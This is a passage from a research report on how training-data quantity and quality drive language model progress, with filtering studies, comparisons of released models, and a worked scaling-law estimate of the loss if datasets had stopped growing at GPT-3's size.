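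*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) had already shown such a reversal in models that match images with captions. From a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs, a popular filter kept the best 10%. After 128 million training samples, training on the filtered set gave 7.5% higher accuracy than training on the whole pool. After about 450 million samples, when the model had seen each filtered pair roughly 35 times, the whole pool gave better results.

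They explain the reversal by giving each quality level its own starting value for training, which falls with every repeat. The best pairs improve the model most at first, but after enough passes, a new mediocre pair improves it more than an excellent one already repeated many times. More compute means more passes over the data, so the best filter becomes less strict.

In language models, the best filter can loosen even without repetition. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compared models trained on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of a pool, and fitted the best percentage to keep as

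F = 0.00004 × C^0.25

The best of the four options moved from 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to a projected 30% at 10²³, though the runs stopped at 6 × 10²¹. None of the runs behind this fit repeated its data, so the shift probably occurs because larger models learn more from varied, noisier text. Taken literally, the formula reaches 100% at 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B. The shift was much slower when the researchers trained a model of fixed size for longer, as developers do when they overtrain. Nait Saada and colleagues, who also avoided repetition, saw no clear trend with compute.

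Mohri and colleagues trained models on about 670 million tokens of unfiltered Common Crawl text and on five filtered versions of the same sample, using as many passes as helped. At 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text did worse than nearly all the filtered versions. From 330 million parameters upwards, it eventually did better than all of them. The best model had 1 billion parameters and a loss of 3.37. The strictest filter was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it left only about 14 million tokens.

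Large models performed well even when junk text was deliberately added to their training data. The team added web documents with their words in random order, up to eight times as much text as the original sample. With enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with most of these additions than without them. Shuffled documents still show which words occur together. Random strings of letters, which lack this information, did harm that mostly faded as models grew.

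A simplified linear model suggests why model size matters. If good and bad text have clearly different inputs, a model with enough capacity can handle each with separate components. A smaller model has to use the same components for both, so learning the bad text interferes with learning the good text. This argument doesn't cover false statements that look like true ones. In a small check of four exam subjects, web pages that supported the right answer were more than ten times as common as pages that contradicted it.

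Raw Common Crawl needs far more compute to overtake RefinedWeb as the pool grows. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it did so after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. For the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that raw Common Crawl would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is around a thousand times the compute of the largest training run that growth in frontier compute would suggest for mid-2026. The estimate extrapolates to a pool 24,000 times the size of the largest they tested, and it is based on loss, which Nait Saada and colleagues found can favour looser filters than benchmarks do.

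The lower extrapolation, 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is for a pool that had already been cleaned and deduplicated, and the higher one, 10³⁰ FLOP, is for the raw crawl. Together they suggest that the largest developers may soon gain little from a strict quality classifier but will need basic cleaning for years. Dropping the classifier and the last round of deduplication from DCLM-Baseline would raise its size from 3.8 trillion to 24 trillion tokens, though many of the added tokens would be near-duplicates. A developer with a fixed crawl could train on the added tokens as compute grew, with a loss in quality that probably shrinks with scale.

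## What comparisons of released models attribute to data

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of training text, but nearly all of them use small models. Released models cover the whole range of sizes and abilities, though developers did not build them as experiments, so any two differ in several ways at once.

### Similar models, more tokens

The simplest comparison holds model size roughly constant. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) compares several models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on eleven tests of knowledge, common sense and programming. The table shows three of these models, with compute calculated using the 6ND formula.

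| Model | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10²² | 34.8% | 76.2% | 53.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 45.8% | 76.2% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 77.0% | 77.0% | 71.3% |

The comparison does not include Meta's Llama 3 8B, whose roughly 15 trillion training tokens would place it between the last two rows.

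The gains are very uneven, with MMLU scores more than doubling while scores on the common-sense test HellaSwag barely changed. Token counts also predict MMLU scores poorly among models of this size. On MMLU, where random guessing gives 25%, five 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens scored between 27.8% and 45.2%. The best of them almost matched Llama 2 7B after training on half as much text. OLMo Twin, trained on 2 trillion tokens, scored 28.2%, less than Llama 1 7B.

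Much else changed along with the token counts. Compute doubled between the two Llama models and rose twentyfold from Llama 2 7B to Qwen3 8B. Qwen3 also comes from a different developer, which used its own tokenizer, text and training recipe. A score for Llama 3 8B would not isolate the effect of token count either, since Meta also changed its tokenizer and filters.

The loss formula gives a rough check on how much the number of tokens alone could have contributed. With the corrected DeepMind constants, it predicts a loss of 1.99 for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on unlimited text, slightly worse than the 1.97 it predicts for Chinchilla. Yet Qwen3 8B scores more than nine points higher than Chinchilla on MMLU. The test set-ups differ somewhat, and the formula describes training on DeepMind's text, not Alibaba's, but a gap that large suggests that much of Qwen3 8B's score comes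 from something other than the number of tokens, such as better text or a better training recipe.

### Dividing the credit between parameters and data

Statistical studies draw on many more models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard sets of text, two from Wikipedia and one known as Penn Treebank. They added the release date to the usual loss formula:

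L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the release date in years and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants a and b measure how quickly better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. The formula has no E because the data were too noisy to estimate it. The researchers tried about 90 versions and chose one that explained about 91% of the variation among models left out of the fit. That version implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly five to fourteen months.

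A Shapley value analysis then divided the improvement between each pair of models among the inputs. This method from game theory switches each input from its old value to its new one and records how far the predicted perplexity falls. Because the result depends on the order of the switches, the method averages over all possible orders.

Suppose perplexity falls from 40 to 20 between two models. Adding the new parameters first lowers it to 30, and adding the new data first lowers it to 32. Parameters then contribute 10 points if added first and 12 if added second, for an average of 11. Data contributes 8 or 10, for an average of 9, or 45% of the total drop.

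| Pair of models | More parameters | More data | Better use of parameters | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 transformer to GPT-2 | 48.7% | 46.3% | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| 2018 transformer to GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| 2018 transformer to Gopher | 56.1% | 31.1% | 1.5% | 11.3% |
| 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |

These comparisons therefore attribute about a third to a half of the progress among these transformers to larger datasets, and somewhat more to larger models. The shares depend heavily on which two models are compared. Between an LSTM from 2016 and the 2018 transformer, none of the progress is attributed to added data and 79% is attributed to added parameters.

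None of the pairs extends past 2021, when developers were mostly making models larger. From GPT-3 to Llama 3.1-405B, tokens rose 52-fold and parameters only 2.3-fold, so the same method would almost certainly attribute the larger share of the gains to data. The table is therefore better evidence about the gains leading up to GPT-3 than about later ones.

The last column is ambiguous because a model may get more from its data either through an algorithm that learns more from each token or through better tokens. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these two effects. They also measure performance by loss on two kinds of text, which may miss gains in skills such as programming.

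### Compute at the frontier

The most recent large study uses benchmark scores instead. It is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), and it covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The outcome is the score y on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, adjusted for guessing:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

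The left side is the log-odds, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where gains are harder to see in the raw score. The period effect captures progress that all developers share. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", includes proprietary methods and better datasets.

The study used this equation to break down the rise in adjusted score from 30.2% for Llama 2 70B, the best model in its first period, to 84.6% for GPT-4.5, the best in its last.

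| Source of the change | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods and data | +0.3 |
| Features of the particular model | −1.3 |
| Total (components are rounded) | +2.5 |

They conclude that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. This is compatible with longer training on more text having driven progress, because they calculated compute as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Their equation assumes that ten times as many tokens help exactly as much as ten times as many parameters. Between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1-405B, added tokens accounted for about four-fifths of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale.

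The frontier result also depends on an uncertain estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI has not disclosed the figure, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If frontier compute had grown 5x a year from Llama 3.1-405B, a model released in early 2025 would have used only about 10²⁶ FLOP. Putting that lower figure into the equation, without refitting it, cuts the contribution of compute from 2.9 to about 1.7. It also removes nearly all of the −1.3, which otherwise implies that GPT-4.5 used its compute unusually badly. Mertens and colleagues still found scaling dominant when they excluded all models with compute estimates from the same outside source, so the finding that scaling dominates is more certain than the size of its contribution.

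The value of compute also varies within their data, where a tenfold increase adds 0.79 to the log-odds across all models but only 0.47 among the larger models of major developers. Most of the 809 models are variants of 211 base models with known token counts, so the sample contains less information about pretraining than its size might suggest.

Away from the frontier, differences between developers are much larger. Microsoft's models performed as if trained with about 60 times the compute of small developers' models, and DeepSeek's as if trained with 2.3 times as much. Microsoft's Phi models were trained partly on synthetic text, which may explain some of Microsoft's lead, but the regression cannot separate the effect of data from that of other methods. Models from the same developer also varied widely. After adjustment for compute, developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile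 was still 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

### Entering tokens and parameters separately

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) records token and parameter counts separately for 92 open models, instead of combining them into compute. It also records details of each model's design and training text, and trains decision trees on these data to predict scores on 12 benchmarks. Decision trees can capture relationships that do not follow a simple formula. The table gives their typical error, in percentage points, on models left out of training.

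| Benchmark | Guess the median score | Parameters and tokens only | All useful features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, with five examples | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| HellaSwag | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| LAMBADA | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |

Using parameter and token counts together reduces the error in predicting MMLU scores by about two-thirds, and adding other features reduces it little further. On programming, the two counts reduce the error by less than a third. Across all the benchmarks, the extra features cut the remaining error by 3% to 28%.

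The most useful features mostly described the training text. Models trained on a larger share of code scored better on programming but worse on several language tests, and a share of 15% to 25% seemed to be a reasonable compromise. Design choices unrelated to size, such as how a model encodes the position of each word, had small effects. Liu and colleagues trained models with 460 million parameters on different data mixes and largely confirmed the pattern for code.

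This analysis includes tokens and parameters as separate variables, but it can't reliably show what share of progress each accounts for, because a good predictor is not necessarily a cause. The method is also suited to comparisons between about 50 billion and 3 trillion tokens, so it is of little use for assessing the later growth to 15 or 36 trillion.

### Why the trends are hard to separate

These studies all have to separate the effects of inputs that grew together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts annual growth at about 5x for compute and 2.5x for datasets, which implies about 2x for parameters.

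Suppose a capability score rises by 1 unit a year along this trend. Let p be the gain from ten times as many parameters, t the gain from ten times as many tokens, and g the yearly gain from everything else. Then

0.30p + 0.40t + g = 1

because 0.30 and 0.40 are the base-10 logarithms of 2 and 2.5. The values p = 1, t = 1 and g = 0.3 fit perfectly, and so do p = 1, t = 0.25 and g = 0.6. Tokens are worth four times as much in the first case as in the second. Only models that depart from the trend can distinguish the two, and those often differ in other ways. Most small overtrained models, for example, are also recent and have carefully chosen text.

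Another problem is that the 2024 formula treats all developers as having equally good methods and data at any given date. Anson Ho, its first author, wrote in a later newsletter post for Epoch AI that this is clearly false. He cited an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

A better measure of capability helps with only part of this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They assume that

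expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C_m − D_b)))

where C_m is here the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Benchmarks that share some models link up, so the scale can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method with a different numbering.

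The method assumes nothing about compute, tokens or dates, so it can measure progress without assuming what caused it. By this measure, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5, on its high setting, scored 2.65, a gap of about a year's progress at that rate. Yet according to the safety report, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Even o1-mini, a smaller model trained to reason at length before answering, scored slightly above GPT-4.5.

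The product of parameters and pretraining tokens therefore can't explain that step. The secret-sauce study excludes reasoning models, so its finding that compute matters most at the frontier applies to the years before those models became the most capable.

### Better data or a few large changes

Researchers disagree about how much of what they call algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

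In his newsletter post, Ho credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the strongest case for data. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. The two models' designs differ, but not obviously by enough to explain a gap that large.

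Released models differ far more in their training text. Developers moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which sells training data, had passed $1 billion in revenue. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute, though someone had to train the teacher first. Capabilities also kept improving in a year when training compute grew little, which is hard to explain by changes that depend on larger training runs.

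Ho is not fully convinced by this account. Some estimates try to exclude distilled models and synthetic text and still find very fast progress.

The opposing case depends on changes that become more valuable as compute grows. If transformers are 10 times as efficient as LSTMs in small runs and 100 times as efficient in large ones, models will seem to improve for years after the switch even if nobody changes the algorithm again. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the total efficiency gain they extrapolate, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two such changes: the transformer and the shift of compute from parameters to tokens.

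*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, estimates that other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 combine to perhaps 10x. Mixture-of-experts designs contribute 2x or 3x, and five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested contribute less than 1.5x together. The essay includes another 2x for changes they left out.

The same essay nevertheless gives data an important role. Training nanochat to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The essay suggests this breakdown of the 600-fold saving:

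| Source | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x |
| More efficient use of the hardware | 2.5x |
| Better data | 8x |

These are guesses by someone who admits having no experience training language models. But the estimate for data is the largest of the four, and it is close to the 12.0x that Patel and Han measured by swapping corpora. The two sides disagree more about how fast algorithms improve each year than about whether better text helps.

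The dispute is mainly about the quality of text, because the compute term already includes the number of tokens. But models trained with equal compute can still differ greatly in how much text they were trained on. Ho points out that gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU than GPT-3 with about the same training compute. By Epoch AI's count, gpt-oss-20b also had about 77 times as many training tokens. The extra text probably explains only a small part of the gain, since an ideal split between parameters and tokens would have been worth just 1.6x to 2.4x for GPT-3.

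### Models built under a limit on text

A few developers have limited the text they use. Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, only on text that is in the public domain or under an open licence, such as research papers, government documents, old books, code and Wikipedia.

After filtering, the collection held about 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens, slightly less than GPT-3's dataset. The first Comma model trained on 1 trillion tokens. The published mixture implies that about 320 billion of these were unique, because the team repeated the best sources six times and used a quarter of the weakest ones. The second model trained on 2 trillion tokens, about two passes through the same mixture. The next table compares both with Llama models of the same size and token count.

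| Test | Llama 1, 1 trillion | Comma, 1 trillion | Llama 2, 2 trillion | Comma, 2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.8% | 42.4% | 45.8% | 49.8% |
| HellaSwag | 76.2% | 62.6% | 76.2% | 64.4% |
| PIQA | 77.2% | 70.8% | 76.7% | 72.5% |
| HumanEval (best of ten attempts) | 19.9% | 36.5% | 26.1% | 44.2% |
| All 11 tests | 53.4% | 54.7% | 55.8% | 57.4% |
| Nine tests without programming | 59.9% | 58.9% | 62.1% | 60.6% |

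Comma leads on average at both token counts, but only because it is much better at programming. Without the two programming tests, it trails by 1.0 and 1.5 points. It does well on exam questions and badly on common sense, probably because its training data has many research papers and few personal blogs, tutorials or hobby sites.

The second Comma model also provides evidence about repeating data. It was trained on twice as many tokens as the first, with almost no new text, and its average score was 2.7 points higher. Meta's doubling of training tokens from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised the average by 2.4 points. Kandpal and colleagues also changed the batch size and learning rate between their runs, and one science test score fell by seven points, so this is not a clean measurement of the effect of repetition. Still, a developer with less unique text than GPT-3's dataset matched Llama 2 7B,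 a 2023 model of the same size. Llama 2 7B was never close to the frontier, however, and Qwen3 8B scores almost 14 points higher than the second Comma model.

The team also restricted the collection by licence rather than by date. About half of it dates from 2020 or later, and the team chose and filtered it with methods from after 2020. The result is therefore evidence about the effect of having little text rather than the effect of having only old text.

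Developers of "vintage" models impose a much stricter limit on dates. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, and a modern model with the same design and compute on web pages. The old-text model did worse on average, mostly on knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language and number tasks.

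The vintage models' programming results reflect what was missing from the old text. Given a few Python examples in the prompt, these models solved some problems, but only with one-line programs or small edits to an example. They improved slowly as compute grew and stayed far behind their modern counterparts.

Some of the gap comes from poor scanning rather than the age of the writing. In separate experiments, training on text from ordinary scanning software was only 30% as efficient as training on the same text typed by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Dating errors narrow the gap, because some later text passed the filters and the model learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany from it.

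*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on even less data. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained for 2.59 passes over 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books.

| Model | Training text | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1700 to 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
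| GPT-2 XL | up to 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| talkie | before 1931 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

TypewriterLM was trained on about five times as much unique text as GPT-2 XL, with about three times as much compute, yet it scored lower on two of the three tests and about the same on the third. GPT-2 XL's modern web pages were more useful for school science and everyday situations than TypewriterLM's larger collection of old books.

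The amount of old text is less of a limit. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could expand their collection to well over a trillion tokens, at least twice the size of GPT-3's dataset.

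## Estimates of the progress lost if datasets had stopped growing

Released models provide little evidence of how much progress would have been lost if datasets had stopped growing. Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG was larger than Llama 3.1-405B and processed fewer tokens than GPT-3, but it has no published counterpart of the same design trained on far more text. The Comma and vintage models tested limits on text more deliberately, but they are 30 to 60 times smaller than Llama 3.1-405B. Estimates therefore have to come from scaling laws, and very few people have published such an estimate.

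### Published estimates

The closest published calculation estimates the effect of a future halt in dataset growth rather than a past one. In an appendix, Villalobos and colleagues fix the training data at 300 trillion tokens, their estimate of the whole usable stock, and assume that developers spend extra compute only on larger models. Using the corrected DeepMind constants, they find that larger models could provide the equivalent of up to two further orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling, but this would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute. They expect this approach to sustain progress, at a slowing rate, for three to six years before a plateau.

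That plateau is the same size whether the dataset holds 300 trillion tokens or 300 billion. In a compute-optimal run, the data term makes up α/(α + β), or 49%, of the reducible loss, so a model of unlimited size trained on the same data removes only the other 51%. With the corrected constants, the same reduction would take a 56-fold increase in compute if model and dataset could both keep growing.

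Other published claims are less exact. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that a model of GPT-4's scale trained on GPT-3's dataset would do substantially worse on every benchmark, even if that dataset grew to the size of GPT-4's with more text of the same kind, but it gives no figure for the gap. A widely read blog post, *chinchilla's wild implications*, used the loss formula to argue that developers might be running out of data, but Besiroglu and colleagues point out that it relied on the original, poorly fitted constants.

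### A worked estimate for Llama 3.1-405B

The estimate below is this report's own calculation of how much worse Llama 3.1-405B would have been if Meta had been limited to 300 billion unique tokens, the number OpenAI processed for GPT-3. Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

With the corrected constants, the formula gives Llama 3.1-405B a model term of 0.044 and a data term of 0.031, so its reducible loss is 0.075 nats per token. If the same model had been trained on 300 billion tokens for one epoch, the data term would have been 0.132 and the reducible loss 0.176.

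To turn that difference into compute, one can ask how large a compute-optimal run on fresh text would have to be to reach the same loss. Combining the formula with the optimal split gives

reducible loss = 1,968 × (C/6)^(−0.178)

and therefore

C = 6 × (1,968/reducible loss)^5.61

A reducible loss of 0.176 corresponds to 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 3.1-405B's loss corresponds to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than Meta used, because its split of compute between parameters and tokens was not quite ideal by these constants. The setback is the ratio of the two compute figures, about 120x. That equals about three years of compute growth at 5x a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for frontier language models.

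| Use of 300 billion unique tokens | Predicted loss | Equivalent compute (FLOP) | Setback | Years of compute growth | Gain since GPT-3 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: Llama 3.1-405B as trained | 1.893 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | none | 0 | 100% |
| One pass, 405 billion parameters | 1.994 | 3.0 × 10²³ | 120x | 3.0 | 9% |
| One pass, 21 trillion parameters | 1.960 | 9.7 × 10²³ | 37x | 2.2 | 31% |
| One pass, unlimited parameters | 1.949 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 23x | 2.0 | 40% |
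| Five passes, repeats worth half | 1.950 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 24x | 2.0 | 39% |
| 52 passes, effective-data formula | 1.910 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.1x | 0.7 | 78% |

The model with 21 trillion parameters would have used all of Meta's compute in one pass over the text. The last two rows assume 405 billion parameters. At that size, five passes would have used about a tenth of the compute, and 52 passes would have used all of it, since 52 × 300 billion tokens is 15.6 trillion.

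The last column shows how much of the step from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1-405B, on a logarithmic scale, would still have occurred if datasets had stopped growing. GPT-3's predicted loss of 2.009 corresponds to 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, so by this measure the full step was equivalent to a 190-fold increase in compute. The column counts only gains from more parameters and more tokens, not from better text or better training methods.

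So a developer who never repeated text would have gained almost nothing from moving to a 405-billion-parameter model. By the same constants, the ideal model for 300 billion tokens has about 15 billion parameters. GPT-3 had nearly 12 times that many and had already used up a good part of the 56x available from larger models, leaving only another 8x.

The one-pass row with unlimited parameters gives the best result that adding parameters could achieve without repeating data, so the setback would have kept growing. If compute rose 25-fold in the two years after Llama 3.1-405B and other developers' training text had grown with it, the setback would have passed 500x by mid-2026.

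### How the result changes with the assumptions

The next table repeats the calculation with other constants and with a later freeze. The C4 constants come from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, which fitted the formula to DeepMind's runs on C4, a cleaned web corpus, with α and β both set to 0.353. The later freeze is at 1.4 trillion tokens, the amount DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022.

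| Use of the frozen text | 300 billion, corrected constants | 300 billion, C4 constants | 300 billion, original constants | 1.4 trillion, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, 405 billion parameters | 120x | 120x | 190x | 13x |
| One pass, all of Meta's compute | 37x | 40x | 78x | 3.5x |
| One pass, unlimited parameters | 23x | 26x | 55x | none |
| Five passes, repeats worth half | 24x | 25x | 38x | 3.6x |
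| As many tokens as Llama 3.1-405B, effective-data formula | 3.1x | 3.2x | 4.1x | 1.3x |

The original constants make every setback larger because, under them, limited text accounts for more of the loss. But the largest change, from 23x to 55x, equals only about half a year of compute growth. The C4 constants give almost the same answers as the corrected ones, which is reassuring, though both sets depend on DeepMind's training runs.

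The estimated loss depends far more on when datasets stopped growing than on the formula's constants. A developer limited to 1.4 trillion tokens would have lost about a year and a half of compute growth with one pass over the data and the same model, and under ten months with five passes. Under the formula, most of the gain from token growth had therefore come by the time datasets reached the low trillions of tokens.

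The estimates also depend on the size assumed for GPT-3's dataset. OpenAI had collected about 500 billion tokens but did not use all of them to train GPT-3. Freezing the supply at 500 billion tokens reduces the estimated setback from 120x to 55x for one pass with 405 billion parameters, and from 23x to 8x with unlimited parameters.

The one-pass results for very large models probably understate the setback. The formula adds separate terms for model size and data, so it predicts the same benefit from extra parameters with a tiny dataset as with a huge one. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* therefore discounts excess parameters as well as repeated tokens. Applying its discount to a single pass with 405 billion parameters raises the setback from 120x to about 270x.

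### Why 52 passes would not have worked so well

The smallest setback in the first table, 3.1x, comes from applying only half of a published formula. The paper that proposed the effective-data formula replaces the parameter count with a smaller number in the same way:

N_eff = U_N × [1 + 5.3 × (1 − e^(−(N/U_N − 1)/5.3))]

U_N is the best model size for one pass over the unique tokens, which is about 15 billion parameters for 300 billion tokens. The constant for extra parameters is 5.3, much lower than the 15.4 for repeated text, so extra parameters lose their value sooner than extra passes. With 300 billion unique tokens, a 405-billion-parameter model has only about 96 billion effective parameters.

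With both discounts, the setback for 52 passes is 14x. It would stay at about 14x however much compute the developer added, because both discounts have nearly reached their limits. The paper fitted its constants after removing runs in which repetition had made the model worse, so the 14x figure excludes the harm from overfitting.

The 2026 studies measured that harm. Chai and Xiong calculated from their results the best way to use compute on a fixed amount of text. As compute increases, the best model size and number of passes at first grow together, with 16 to 24 training tokens per parameter. Then the loss stops falling, and any further compute raises it. They estimate that this point comes at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes for 500 million unique tokens, and at 297 million parameters and 5.6 passes for 1 billion.

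If those proportions held at 300 billion tokens, the best model would have about 90 billion parameters and train for five or six passes over the data. If repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones, the setback would be about 70x.

The overfitting penalty of Lovelace and colleagues gives an intermediate estimate. Its weakest version, which they fitted to the 2023 runs, adds 0.20 nats to the loss of a 405-billion-parameter model after 52 passes over the data, more than the entire gain since GPT-3. A smaller model trained for fewer passes would do better, and the best combination is about 220 billion parameters and ten passes.

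| Rule for repetition | Parameters | Passes | Setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount on repeated tokens only | 405 billion | 52 | 3.1x |
| Discounts on tokens and parameters | 405 billion | 52 | 14x |
| Weak overfitting penalty | 220 billion | 10 | 22x |
| Chai and Xiong's best allocation, scaled up | 90 billion | 5.5 | 70x |

All four rows are rough estimates because they combine the DeepMind constants with rules for repetition that other groups fitted to different models and text. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, so their result is a poor guide to what a careful developer could do. For a developer who repeats the text and tunes training sensibly but has no new methods, the most reasonable range seems to be a setback of 14x to 22x, or 1.6 to 1.9 years of compute growth.

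### How far better recipes might move the answer

Developers who knew they would get no more text would have looked for better ways to use it. The data savings that Kim and colleagues estimated for 200 million tokens come on top of ordinary repetition. Applying them to the case of five passes with repeats worth half gives the following setbacks:

| Recipe | Data saving | Setback | Years of compute growth |
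|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary repetition | 1x | 24x | 2.0 |
| Strong weight decay, limit for one model | 2.29x | 8x | 1.3 |
| Best ensemble trained | 3.75x | 4.6x | 0.9 |
| Limit for large ensembles | 5.17x | 3.2x | 0.7 |

It is uncertain whether the savings carry over to datasets 1,500 times larger. The fitted curves for the three recipes have nearly equal exponents (0.23 to 0.24) and limits (1.89 to 1.96 nats), which suggests that the savings would carry over, but Kim and colleagues call the fits noisy.

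Meta could not have trained the best ensemble in 2024. Scaled up to 300 billion tokens, it would take about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, eight times the compute used for Llama 3.1-405B, to reach a result that a run on fresh data could reach with about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Strong weight decay takes much less compute. If the results of the smaller studies hold at this scale, it could remove up to about a third of the setback on a logarithmic scale, though reaching that limit also takes a very large model.

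### From lost compute to lost capability

A setback in compute says little about what a model could no longer do. Ho and colleagues provide a rough conversion, because they also estimated how their capability score rises with training compute. They fitted a straight line within each of three Llama families, whose members share a training recipe. On average, the score rises by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, with estimates from 0.12 to 0.20 for the separate families. The capability lost is then

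lost capability = 0.168 × ln(setback)

They also relate the score to the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Task length grows as e^(3.69 × score), which explains 85% of the variation among the models they compared.

| Case | Setback | Capability lost (range) | Years of overall progress | Tasks shorter by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, 405 billion parameters | 120x | 0.80 (0.57 to 0.95) | 1.5 | 19x |
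| One pass, unlimited parameters | 23x | 0.53 (0.38 to 0.63) | 1.0 | 7x |
| 52 passes, discounts on tokens and parameters | 14x | 0.45 (0.32 to 0.53) | 0.8 | 5x |
| 52 passes, discount on tokens only | 3.1x | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.23) | 0.3 | 2x |

For comparison, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are 0.56 apart on this scale, and the original GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 apart. The progress lost in the middle two cases would therefore have been somewhat less than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

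The setbacks look about half as long in years of overall progress as in years of compute growth, because compute is only one source of progress. Compute growth of 5x a year adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units, annually. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, and Ho and colleagues attribute about 0.30 of that to better algorithms and data at constant compute. Losing three years of compute growth would therefore set overall progress back by about a year and a half, provided the other improvements continue as before.

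Some of the 0.30 comes from better text, and that part might have been smaller with a frozen dataset because developers would have had less text to choose from. On the other hand, 0.168 may be too high for this purpose. The smaller Llama 3 models are heavily overtrained, so going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters takes about 50 times the compute but, according to the loss formula, is equivalent to using about 270 times as much. Correcting for this would reduce the estimate for the Llama 3.1 family from 0.12 to about 0.085 and would also reduce the estimated capability losses.

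### What the loss formula leaves out

The formula treats every token as the same kind of text. If the freeze had also fixed the dataset's content, developers would have lost the gains from better data selection. For small models, *pretraining progress is mostly data* estimates these gains at 1.51x a year, or about 5x over the four years between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1-405B. Multiplying this by the 23x for one pass with unlimited parameters gives about 120x. This figure is rough because selection may matter less for large models. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that better data accounts for most of the progress usually credited to algorithms. If so, freezing the content of datasets could have slowed progress as much as freezing their size.

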